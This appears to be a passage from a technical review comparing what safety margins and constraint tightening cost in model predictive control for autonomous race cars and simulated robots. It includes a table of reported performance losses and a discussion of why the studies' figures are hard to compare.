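Bongard, Krieger and Lohmann (2026), in *Dynamic Constraint Tightening for Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Racing via Contraction Analysis*, simulated a race car whose controller overestimated the tyres' grip. They designed the margin for a 2.5% error in peak tyre force, then halved the rear tyres' grip on part of a bend. Ordinary MPC was already driving at the tyres' limit, so the car spun and did not recover. With tightened constraints, the car entered the bend more slowly, wobbled briefly and drove on. In another test, with tyre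 parameters off by 5%, ordinary MPC also ran into planning problems it could not solve and strayed far from its path.

Tightening raised the median time to solve the planning problem from 1.86 to 2.25 ms. The 99th percentile fell from 3.81 to 3.46 ms because ordinary MPC had numerical trouble at its limits. Bongard and colleagues report no lap times, so how much the margin slowed a normal lap is unknown.

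*Cautious Model Predictive Control using Gaussian Process Regression* (2017) raced a physical miniature car with and without a learned correction to its model. The learned controller also tightened its constraints according to the remaining uncertainty. Its average lap was 0.71 s, or almost 7%, shorter than that of ordinary MPC. The original model was poorly tuned, so the better model probably accounts for much of the gain. Running the learned model without the margin would have separated the effect of the better model from that of the margin. *Cautious NMPC with Gaussian Process Dynamics for Autonomous Miniature Race Cars* (2017) ran a related simulation with noise, in which the baseline controller lost the track in eight cases. A reference controller lapped slightly faster than the cautious ones but broke the limits more.

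Pitschi, Sagmeister and colleagues (2026), in *Stability Control for Real World Testing in Autonomous Racing*, raised the acceleration setting of a simulated full-size race car step by step until it failed to complete three laps. Their stability control corrects the brakes and steering when the car begins to slide. It let the car drive at higher settings with each of three motion controllers and improved its lap times. The wheel-slip part of the system let the car brake and accelerate harder without locking or spinning its wheels. Better low-level control can therefore recover lap time that would be lost with a wider margin.

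### Reported costs

| Work | Setting | Measure | Effect of the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fici and colleagues | Balancing robot, simulation | Starts recovered | 58.48% with and without |
| Gazar and colleagues (2020) | Humanoid in a hallway, simulation | Average tracking cost | Lower for stochastic MPC at 1% risk than for tube MPC |
| Gazar and colleagues (2023) | Quadruped on stepping stones, simulation | Tracking cost of undisturbed plans | 1.1–1.2% higher, with success up from about half to 100% |
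| *Disturbance-aware minimum-time planning strategies for motorsport vehicles with probabilistic safety certificates* | Racing, planned lines | Sector time | 0.79–2.57% longer |
| *Parsimonious disturbance-aware minimum-time planning with parametric uncertainty* | Racing, simulation | Median sector time | 1.1–1.6% longer, with survival up from 11.1% to 34.5–58.5% |
| Masoni and colleagues | Two drivers in a simulator | Lap time | Slightly longer with a grip margin |
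| *Cautious Model Predictive Control using Gaussian Process Regression* | Miniature race car, hardware | Average lap time | Almost 7% shorter, with a better model as well |
| Compton and colleagues | Hopper at a narrow gap, simulation | Travel time | No passage with a fixed tube at full speed, 40 s at low speed, 20 s with a learned tube |
| As and colleagues | Race car, hardware | Reward | No loss between simulation and reality |
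| *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* | Benchmark tasks, simulation | Reward | Lower for SPiDR than for Dejavu, which keeps learning from real data |
| Kataoka and colleagues | Block assembly, simulation | Training steps to 90% success | 45% more with a floor-contact cap of 2.5 than with 5.0 |

The percentages in the table measure different things. One per cent of a lap time is a number of seconds, but one per cent of a tracking cost depends on how the researchers weighted position, speed and effort. Percentages of reward are even less meaningful, because adding a constant to the reward changes them without changing the policy. The mixing bound avoids this problem by using the difference between two rewards.

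The baselines differ too. A margin appears to reduce performance more when compared with a plan that is never carried out than with a controller that fails in half of its runs. The racing plans and the quadruped's tracking cost leave out failures, whereas the miniature car's lap times come from driving on a real track. The margins also give different levels of protection, from allowing a 1% risk at one moment to covering the worst disturbance at every step, and few studies tested more than two or three margin sizes. To compare the performance losses, researchers would have to test several margins on the same robot under the same disturbances and count the time lost in failed runs.
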